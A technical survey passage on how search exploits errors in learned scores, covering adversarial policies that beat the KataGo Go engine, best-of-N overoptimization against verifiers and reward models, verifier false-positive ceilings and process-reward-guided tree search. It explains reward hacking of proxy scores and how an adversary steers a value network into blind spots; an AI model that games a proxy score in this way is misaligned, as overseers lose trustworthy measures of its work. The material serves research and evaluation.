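# Search that exploits errors in learned value functions and verifiers: evidence from Go engines and language models

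## What a learned score is and what it means for search to exploit it

A learned score is a number that a trained neural network assigns to a candidate, such as a move in a board game, an answer to a maths problem or a partial line of reasoning. Many systems produce a batch of candidates, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. The score stands in for the ground truth, a fact that the system cannot check when it chooses, such as whether the move leads to a won game or whether the answer is right. Papers on the subject often call the learned score the "proxy reward" and the ground truth the "true reward" or "gold reward".

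No learned score matches its ground truth everywhere. Some candidates score too high, and a search for the highest score tends to select them. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the general problem. A search "exploits" a score when it selects candidates that the score overrates, and the term doesn't imply intention.

### Three learned scores

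In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can read most of them out to the end, and strong programs estimate instead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, makes its estimates. Its neural network has a policy head, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A network that estimates how likely a position or partial solution is to end in success is called a value network. KataGo's value network learns from games the program plays against itself, with each game's result as the target. These results are the ground truth, but they come only from games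 in which both sides played as KataGo plays.

A verifier estimates whether a complete solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for grade-school maths in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a language model briefly on worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on these marks to output the probability that a solution is correct. A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. In one example from the paper, the solution subtracts 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of the price of the gold one, and the verifier rates it correct.

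Labels based only on final answers count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Anyone testing a verifier therefore has to specify whether the ground truth is a correct answer or a sound argument. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that when the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive.

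A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so it has something to report before the solution is finished. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define its ground truth exactly. Let s be the problem plus the steps written so far. The reward r(s) is 1 if s is a finished solution with the correct answer and valid steps, and 0 otherwise. The value of s is

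v(s) = r(s) + max v(s + a),

where the maximum runs over every possible next step a. So v(s) is 1 if at least one continuation reaches a correct solution and 0 if none does, and the PRM estimates the probability that it is 1. Take a train that covers 120 km in 2 hours, and ask how far it goes in 5. After the step "120 ÷ 2 = 60 km per hour" the value is 1, because "60 × 5 = 300" can follow. After "120 ÷ 2 = 70" it is 0, since no later step makes that one valid.

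### Three ways to search with a score

Best-of-N is the simplest search. A model generates N candidates independently and the system returns the one with the highest learned score. Suppose a model answers "17 × 6" three times and a verifier gives 102 a score of 0.7, 92 a score of 0.8 and 112 a score of 0.2. Best-of-3 returns 92, although the correct answer, 102, was among the candidates.

The other two methods are forms of tree search, which builds solutions step by step, branches, and uses scores of partial solutions to decide which to extend. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. At each step it extends each of them in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps only the best. Suppose the problem is to find the price of 12 pens at 3 for £2, and the beam holds two partial solutions. The search generates three first steps, with scores in parentheses: "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs"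 (0.9), "12 × 2 = 24" (0.6) and "each pen costs two-thirds of a pound" (0.4). It permanently drops the third, although that step leads to the correct answer of £8, as the first does.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores some moves more than others and adjusts its focus as new evaluations come in. In each cycle, called a visit, it follows promising and little-explored branches down the tree, adds a new position at the end, evaluates it, and passes the evaluation back up to every position on the way. Suppose a Go engine's first visits to moves A and B score them 0.6 and 0.5. The next visit goes to A, evaluates the opponent's best reply and gets 0.2. A's average drops to 0.4, so the following visit goes to B. When the visits run out, the engine typically plays the most-visited move.

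The search budget is how much a search examines, measured by N in best-of-N and by visits per move in MCTS. The methods also differ in where the score must be accurate. Best-of-N that scores only finished solutions needs accurate scores only for those, while beam search needs them at every step. MCTS in a Go engine can correct a bad estimate by looking further ahead, but the later estimates come from the same network.

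Cinquin and colleagues distinguish three cases for a process reward model (PRM). If it ranks every partial solution correctly, the best search takes the top-rated step each time. If only its scores for complete solutions are informative, the best search collects complete solutions and returns the top-rated one. If its scores for partial solutions are informative but contain errors, they don't settle which objective the search should use.

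### Two ways in which search meets errors

In the simpler case, the system runs the search itself. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high, which is known as the winner's curse. It can happen even when estimates are unbiased on average, because picking the highest score favours both good candidates and those the scorer happened to overrate.

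Best-of-N search selects only from text the model produces unaided, so a mistake that appears once in a million samples is very unlikely to turn up at N = 100. Training the model on the score removes this limit because it changes what the model writes and can make a rare mistake common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper without new language-model experiments, therefore distinguishes selection by a fixed procedure, repeated adaptation to a fixed scorer, and the case where someone also repairs the scorer and the optimization starts over. A defence that works in one of these cases may fail in another.

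An outside party can also run the search. Wang and colleagues study a fixed Go engine, which they call the victim, and train an adversary policy solely to beat it. The adversary plays only legal moves. Its makers can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights.

This differs from the auction because the adversary is trying to win, not to maximize the victim's score. It does so by steering the game into positions that the victim's value network misjudges. Such positions may hardly ever occur in ordinary play, so a low error rate on ordinary games is little protection. The effect of the victim's search budget is also less clear. In best-of-N, a larger budget gives more chances to pick an overrated candidate. With more visits, an engine under attack might find the trap in time, or might not, if the network also misjudges the later positions.

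### Telling exploitation from noise

Every learned score makes mistakes, and many of them are harmless. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that learn from an imperfect checker, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability depends on the question or on features of the answer, as when a checker accepts anything containing a certain keyword. A search or a training run can steer towards answers with that keyword, but random errors give it no pattern to follow. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable only when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

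In an invented example, a model solves a problem correctly half the time. Best-of-N samples N solutions and returns the one a verifier rates highest, picking at random among ties. Verifier A accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, at random. Verifier B judges every solution correctly except the 1% that contain a particular wrong shortcut, which it rates above all others. With A, the chance that best-of-N returns a right answer is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5^N. With B, it is 0.99^N − 0.49^N, the chance that no sample contains the shortcut and at least one is right.

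| N | Verifier A (random errors, 10%) | Verifier B (one blind spot, 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 89% | 93% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0% |

B makes a tenth as many errors and is the better verifier at N = 6, but is useless at N = 1,000. A blind spot is a class of inputs, like B's shortcut, on which the score is confidently and systematically wrong. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the training studies they survey that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

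Most scores are graded rather than yes or no, and there the mathematics of noise is well understood. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, take a score equal to the ground truth plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the score then buys ground truth in the proportion

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)).

If the ground truth and the score's error have equal variance, a candidate that scores two points above the mean is, on average, one point above the mean in ground truth. Search therefore gains less than the score indicates, but the ground truth still rises with the score. Overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the ground truth falls, requires a different kind of error.

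Noise with extreme values can do more damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the noise is independent of quality but heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, the highest-scoring candidates end up no better than average. Such noise cannot make search worse than random selection, because when errors are independent of quality, a better candidate is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. A system whose picks are worse than a single random sample must therefore have errors that favour bad candidates. If quality falls from a peak as search increases but stays above that of a random sample, heavy-tailed noise could also be the cause. Checking whether the wrongly selected candidates share a feature can help distinguish the two explanations.

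To distinguish exploitation from real improvement, one has to measure the ground truth independently of the score as the search budget or optimization pressure rises. The score alone is not enough, because under best-of-N, adding candidates to a batch never lowers the winning score and can raise it even when the ground truth doesn't improve. A gap between the score and the truth isn't evidence of exploitation either. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same constant for every candidate. It still ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

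Detecting exploitation also requires measuring the true reward at many search budgets. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. For best-of-N, they prove that, under standard assumptions, it changes direction at most once. In the rise-and-fall case, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, and a test that stops below it will not show the decline.

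Independent measurement is easy in some settings, such as comparing a maths answer with a key or finishing a Go game and counting the points. Egashira and colleagues use sums whose exact answer a program can compute, and track the true reward separately from the faulty checker's reward. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model as the ground truth in place of human judges, and acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the judges' labels and what people actually want. Even with an answer key, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

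Exploitation by an outside adversary needs a somewhat different test, because a high win rate could simply mean that the adversary is the stronger player. Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. A player who was better at Go in general would not lose to the ordinary opponent. Wang and colleagues also measure the computing power the attack uses, to rule out simply training a copy of the victim for longer.

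### The tests

1. Raise N in best-of-N and check the chosen answers against the key.
2. Let a process reward model guide a tree search over partial solutions, and see whether accuracy beats best-of-N.
3. Optimize directly against a process reward model and check whether the reasoning improves along with the score.
4. Change the rule that picks the winner, or retrain the verifier, and raise the pressure again.
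5. Train an opponent against a fixed Go engine and see whether it wins reliably without playing good Go.
6. Give the engine more visits per move and record how often the opponent still wins.
7. Retrain the engine against the attack, then train the attack anew against the retrained engine, which makes it an adaptive attack.

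## Best-of-N selection and the point where more samples lower accuracy

Best-of-N is the easiest search method to test for exploitation, because raising N selects more strongly for high verifier scores without changing the verifier or the model that generates the answers. If accuracy drops as N grows, the extra samples must include wrong answers that the verifier scores above correct ones.

### Running the test

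1. Freeze the generator, its sampling settings and the verifier.
2. Take several hundred problems that have an answer key and that neither model saw in training.
3. Draw one large pool of M answers to each problem. Record each answer's learned score and whether it matches the key.
4. For a range of N, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, work out how often the top-scoring answer in a random batch of N is right.
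5. Plot that accuracy against N on a logarithmic axis, with the winners' mean learned score beside it.

Step 4 needs no new samples. The pool of M answers is sorted from lowest to highest score. The answer in position i is selected from a random batch of N if the batch contains it and the other N − 1 answers all come from the i − 1 below it. This happens with probability C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The accuracy at N is the sum of these probabilities over the positions that hold right answers. Gao and colleagues also compute every intermediate N from one pool, because redrawing batches at random is noisier and slower.

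Plotting pass@N as well is helpful. It is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is right, and so the accuracy a perfect verifier would reach. Accuracy at N equals pass@N times the share of those solvable problems on which the verifier picks a right answer. Since pass@N never falls as N grows, any drop in accuracy comes from the verifier's picks. A test with more problems can detect smaller drops. With 500 problems and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about two percentage points.

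### A worked example

In an invented case, each sample has a 20% chance of being right. One sample in a thousand is a trap, a wrong answer that outscores everything else. Right answers outrank all the other wrong ones. As with verifier B earlier, best-of-N succeeds when the batch contains no trap and at least one right answer, so

accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

To follow the learned score too, let a trap score 1.0, a right answer 0.9 and any other wrong answer 0.4.

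| N | Accuracy | Mean score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.85 |
| 24 | 97% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.96 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 24. At N = 1,000, the batch almost certainly contains a right answer, and about 200 on average, but the system returns a wrong one nearly two times in three. The mean score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline in accuracy.

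Making the trap ten times rarer moves the peak only from N = 24 to about N = 35, but accuracy doesn't drop substantially until N is about ten times larger than before. Accuracy is 99.6% at the peak, 99.0% at N = 100, 90% at N = 1,000 and 37% at N = 10,000. On a 500-problem test that stops at N = 100, the drop from the peak is only three problems, which would be easy to miss.

Some real problems have a trap that the generator writes often, some have one that it almost never writes, and some have none. A curve averaged over such problems therefore falls more gradually than this one and can level off above zero.

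### The decline in grade-school maths

Cobbe and colleagues reported an early and clear case of more samples lowering accuracy. They built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems written by people, and kept 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The researchers trained the generator for only two passes over the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied. The verifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution will be correct, which made it less prone to overfitting than a verifier that scores only the finished solution.

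Verification worked well at moderate N. When a verifier picked the best of 100 solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger.

They then varied the number of solutions that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked for each problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and fell beyond that. They inferred from the shape of this curve that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of further search. They used 100 solutions in their other experiments because that captured most of the gain with modest computation.

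In another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues that fits this explanation, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and the verifier stayed useful even when it was far smaller than the generator. They take this as a hint that the verifier often relies on coarse cues instead of checking the argument. Such cues usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a wrong answer can also have the cues typical of right ones.

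The verifier was trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions, 100 for each of 7,500 problems. A kind of mistake that occurred once in a thousand samples would have appeared about 750 times with the label "incorrect". The mistakes the verifier still misses are probably rarer than that, specific to one problem, or too subtle for a model of that size to recognise. A search over more than 400 samples begins to find the first two kinds.

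Cobbe and colleagues also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions instead of returning the highest-ranked one. With 100 samples, voting worked best among the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200 samples, among roughly the top 30. Voting helps when the wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly reach different answers while the correct solutions agree. It doesn't help when many samples reach the same wrong answer, because that answer can win the vote.

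### A formula for the rise and fall

Cobbe and colleagues measured one curve for one scorer. Gao and colleagues measured how the curve depends on the scorer. This takes far more ground-truth labels than people can cheaply supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its output the gold score. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, set aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then used best-of-n to select answers by the proxy's score, and they used the gold score to measure how good the selected answers were.

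They measured search pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-n returns with those that the generator writes unaided, and it has an exact value. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density over winners is

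KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula doesn't depend on the scorer, so for a given n, a good scorer and a bad one move the output equally far but in different directions.

Gao and colleagues define a distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score of an unselected answer to zero on average. For best-of-n, the gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. α is the rate at which selection gains quality at the start, and β is the rate at which that gain wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β, where best-of-n does no better than a single sample.

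With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| n | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks near n = 150. Because d grows only with the square root of log n, the score then declines slowly and would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million. A test up to n = 1,000 would show little more than a plateau.

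Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores in best-of-n runs up to n = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, though it seems to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

A larger proxy has a smaller β, so its curve peaks later and falls more gently. β changes smoothly enough that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as much data helped substantially, while making four passes over the same data had no effect. A larger generator started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. These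 results suggest that the safe number of samples depends mainly on the proxy, though the study tested only two generator sizes.

They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and selection would keep choosing longer answers after extra length stopped helping. In their account, ordinary noise lowers α instead.

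The synthetic setup also has a weakness. The gold model and the proxies are all versions of the same kind of network, and Gao and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated. The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model and a proxy share. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve using GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth. It covers methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), described the results with about half the error of a quadratic fit. Smaller models also relied more strongly on simple features such as length.

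### A steeper fall in small models

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-N selection on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The paper scored each choice by whether the final answer was correct.

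| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The middle column slightly exaggerates the fall because each entry is the highest of several noisy measurements, an example of the winner's curse. On GSM8K, the 95% interval around the peak is only ±1.2 points, so the fall of almost eight points is too large to be noise. Accuracy on GSM8K showed the same rise and fall with two other small reward models.

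The 1.7% figure for BIG-Bench Hard needs a separate explanation, because many of the benchmark's questions offer only a few options and blind guessing would score much higher. The winning responses probably share some fault, such as never stating an answer in the form the grader expects. In that case the scorer's error would be systematic rather than random, because it would be favouring a style of response that fails the task.

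The scorer, OASST, was a general preference model trained on people's rankings of chat replies, not on which answers to maths problems are correct. The generator was small and also not built for the task, and on two of the three benchmarks right answers were scarce, which gave the scorer more wrong answers to overrate. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the common shortcut of using an off-the-shelf reward model to choose among reasoning samples, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall with a strong verifier trained on the task. Yu and colleagues present the decline mainly as motivation for a remedy, a penalty on responses unlike the generator's typical ones.

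### Pass/fail verifiers and their ceiling

Some verifiers only accept or reject. A system that uses one typically keeps sampling until an answer passes and then returns that answer. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer (its true positive rate) and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (its false positive rate). Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

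- The verifier accepts a right answer, with probability pt.
- It accepts a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It rejects the answer, and the system samples again.

Rejections only postpone the outcome. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the returned answer is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If 20% of samples are right and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. Halving the false positive rate raises it to 91%. If only 2% of samples are right, the same verifier gives a ceiling of 29%. More samples therefore cannot fully make up for a weak generator, because it produces more wrong answers for every right one. Only a false positive rate of zero removes the ceiling. Proof checkers come close to that, since a proof that passes is correct. If such a checker rejects some right answers, the only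 effect is that more samples are needed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifier was the set of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program's output) that comes with each problem in two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Unit tests aren't a learned score, but the same formula applies to them. The paper used much larger hidden test suites for the same problems as the ground truth. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

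Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The formula predicts this ordering even if the tests accept wrong programs from every model at the same rate. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

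The share of false positives among accepted programs rises with the number of attempts, even though each sample is independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues fit a simple statistical model to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In their fit, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them on 87% of attempts, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so accuracy can reach at most 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. After one rejection, 83% of the tasks still open are hard, and on these the next attempt is more likely to produce an accepted wrong program (22%) than a right one (13%).

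More attempts still don't lower accuracy under this procedure, because the search ends at the first accepted program. A further attempt can only turn "no answer" into a right or wrong answer. The value of the results can fall, however, if wrong programs do harm. Suppose a right program is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one is worth −1. In the fitted model, the second attempt then adds 0.02 per task on average and the third subtracts 0.01, so it is best to stop after two.

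The measured optima were low too. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the benefit of accepting a right one. At a ratio of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Across their settings it was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command families, however, the false positive rate rose much more slowly, and the best number of attempts was much larger when the penalty was low. They found no intuitive reason for the difference. The low optimum also depends on the size of the penalty, which they varied but didn't measure for any real use.

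### Curves that keep rising

Grading by final answer misses solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which are one kind of false positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators check solutions that automatic grading had marked correct for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misused concepts. One test used best-of-N with a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 90 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

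Automatic accuracy and the annotators' stricter accuracy both generally rose with N, and the gap between them persisted. In these results, a larger search neither eliminated false positives (solutions marked correct despite bad reasoning) nor made them dominant. Their share of the solutions marked correct grew with problem difficulty and depended more on which model was used than on model size. A specialised maths model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a general model with 70 billion, which tended to jump to its answers.

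The study also suggests that pass@N overestimates how much a better verifier could improve accuracy. Under automatic grading, pass@N was far higher than best-of-N accuracy. The gap was smaller under the annotators' standard, because many of the right answers that best-of-N missed came from bad reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues were able to check only small problem sets by hand.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest case in which accuracy does not fall as the number of samples grows. The researchers fine-tuned a generator from GPT-4, drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and compared three ways of choosing among them. A process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. An outcome reward model, like the GSM8K verifier, was trained only on whether final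 answers were correct. The third method was a majority vote, with no learned score.

With all 1,860 solutions, the process reward model picked a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model on 72.4% and the majority vote on 69.6%. The process reward model led at every N, by a margin that grew with N. Its accuracy rose over a range extending well past the 400 samples at which the GSM8K verifier had peaked.

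Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 individual solution steps, and how they chose the solutions to label probably matters a great deal here. They repeatedly generated many solutions to each problem, ranked them with the current reward model, and sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to the labellers. They retrained the model after each of ten rounds, so in effect they trained it on the failures of a best-of-N search. Fewer than one in seven solutions in this main phase reached the right answer.

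In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model instead of human labellers, training on convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on a random selection, which suggests that the choice of solutions does help. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable in that experiment and brought no further gain.

### What separates the two kinds of curve

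The scorers whose curves turned down were trained on different data from Lightman and colleagues' process reward model, which was trained on wrong answers that a search against it had already found. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was trained on a random sample of the generator's solutions, which contained many examples of common mistakes and very few of rare ones. The preference model in Yu and colleagues' experiment, whose curve fell steeply, was trained on chat replies.

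Lightman and colleagues also tested their models on recent exam questions, including some outside the models' training subject. When each model chose the best of 100 solutions to 45 calculus questions, the process reward model got 86.7% right and the outcome reward model got 68.9%. A majority vote, which uses no scorer, got 80.0%. The vote also beat the outcome reward model on the chemistry and physics questions.

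This comparison is confounded because Lightman and colleagues' scorer was also much larger than the GSM8K verifier, judged steps as well as answers, and chose from a stronger generator's samples. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a larger scorer trained on more data would delay a downturn even without the other differences. The reward model whose accuracy kept rising in Wang, Yang and colleagues' test was also large, at 72 billion parameters, and was trained for mathematics. Varying one of these factors at a time, with N in the thousands, would show how much each contributes. None of these curves involves a verifier that writes out a long argument before giving a score, and Wang, Yang and colleagues list the lack of long-reasoning models among their study's limitations.

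The effect of drawing more samples also depends on how the system uses the verifier's score. If it picks the highest-scoring answer, a wrong answer sampled later can replace a correct one, so accuracy can fall. This can't happen if the system stops at the first answer that passes, because it draws no further samples.

A rising accuracy curve is evidence only about the numbers of samples tested. If each of the 500 competition problems had a trap that the generator writes once in 10,000 samples, best-of-1,860 would have lost about 17% of its right answers, and a loss that large would probably have shown in the curve. If the generator wrote each trap once in a million samples, the loss would have been about 0.2%, or one problem in 500, so the curve can't show whether traps that rare exist.

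## Tree search guided by scores for single reasoning steps

Tree search uses the learned score after every reasoning step instead of only once at the end. Errors in the score can therefore mislead the search at every step, and the search cannot recover from some of these mistakes.

### Why scoring steps is riskier than scoring answers

Suppose a solution takes eight steps and the search keeps only the top-rated candidate at each one. If each choice has a 99% chance of keeping a correct answer reachable, one is still reachable after all eight steps 92% of the time. At 95% per step this falls to 66%, and at 90% to 43%. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that later steps never repair a bad one. Language models sometimes repair their mistakes, so actual losses may be smaller.

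Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. In their analysis, a search that keeps one candidate fails as soon as one non-viable candidate scores higher than every viable one. A beam that keeps four loses every viable candidate only if four non-viable ones outscore them all, so a wider beam makes this failure rarer but still possible. Sampling more candidates per step adds viable ones, but it also gives non-viable ones more chances to get a high score by chance.

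Partial solutions are also harder to score than finished answers, because their scores are forecasts about steps that the model has not yet written. Joo and Klabjan's analysis assumes that scoring errors are largest at the earliest steps, on which all later steps depend. If a beam search wrongly drops a partial solution, it never generates the continuation that would have exposed the mistake. Its later candidates all descend from steps that the scorer rated highly, so they vary less than independent samples and can share an error.

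### Where step scores come from

Lightman and colleagues paid people to judge individual steps. A cheaper method, used in most of the studies below, has the generator write several continuations from a partial solution and labels it with the share of them that reach the right answer. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the label has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises existing methods for often reducing such limited evidence to a single number, and proposes a process reward model (PRM) that also outputs how reliable its score is.

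These labels can also credit invalid steps, because reasoning models often correct themselves and may still reach the right answer after a bad step. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) offers this as a possible reason why PRMs accept flawed reasoning. Long solutions are another difficulty. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how errors at different steps relate, that the expected error of one kind of PRM grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

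A beam search can fail even when the scorer makes no errors, if each score is an average over what the generator would write next. Suppose one opening earns full marks one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always earns a fifth of the marks. Their average scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so a search that keeps only one opening picks the second and can never earn full marks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs such cases, in which beam search misses a far better response unless its width grows exponentially with the response's length.

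### A comparison on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues tested whether step scores help. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, as the generator, along with the PRM released for it. They ran best-of-8 and several tree searches on 23 problem sets, from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics, and averaged accuracy over the sets.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Runs that reached an answer |
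|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score of last step | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, 4 kept | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Greedy, 6 samples per step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy, 20 samples per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

At least one of the eight samples was right on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM could have gained about seven points by choosing better among finished solutions. No tree search beat best-of-8, although MCTS generated eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 did. Beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly from best-of-8, and both greedy searches were slightly but significantly worse.

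One problem set, MMLU_STEM, pulls down the average for MCTS. On its science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 sets, MCTS averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, so the two roughly tie, but MCTS uses much more computation.

In this experiment, MCTS completed each new partial solution and used only the PRM's scores for the finished solutions. It therefore avoided the early scores, which were the least reliable. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

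Some of that decline would occur with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is less settled early on. Suppose that after the first step half of the partial solutions succeed 40% of the time and the other half 60%. A score that gave these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the final result. In general, the highest correlation that a perfect estimate of the success probability p can reach is

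√( Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) ),

where m is the average of p. The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 shows that early scores are weaker guides, but not how much of the weakness a better PRM could remove.

The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the PRM's training sets, than on the other sets. This gap persisted back to about 30 steps before the end, where both correlations were low. For the last step's score, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. One exception was SVAMP, a set of simple word problems much like those in GSM8K, where the correlation was 0.70 although the PRM had not trained on that set.

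### Exploitation or weak guidance

These results could mean that the searches found steps the PRM overrates, or only that its scores were of little help. The two greedy runs are the most direct evidence, because they differ only in how hard they maximize the score. Accuracy was 71.6% with 6 samples per step and 71.2% with 20, though the run with 20 samples had a slightly better average rank across the problem sets. Exploitation should lower accuracy as the number of samples grows, but the increase seems to have had no effect here.

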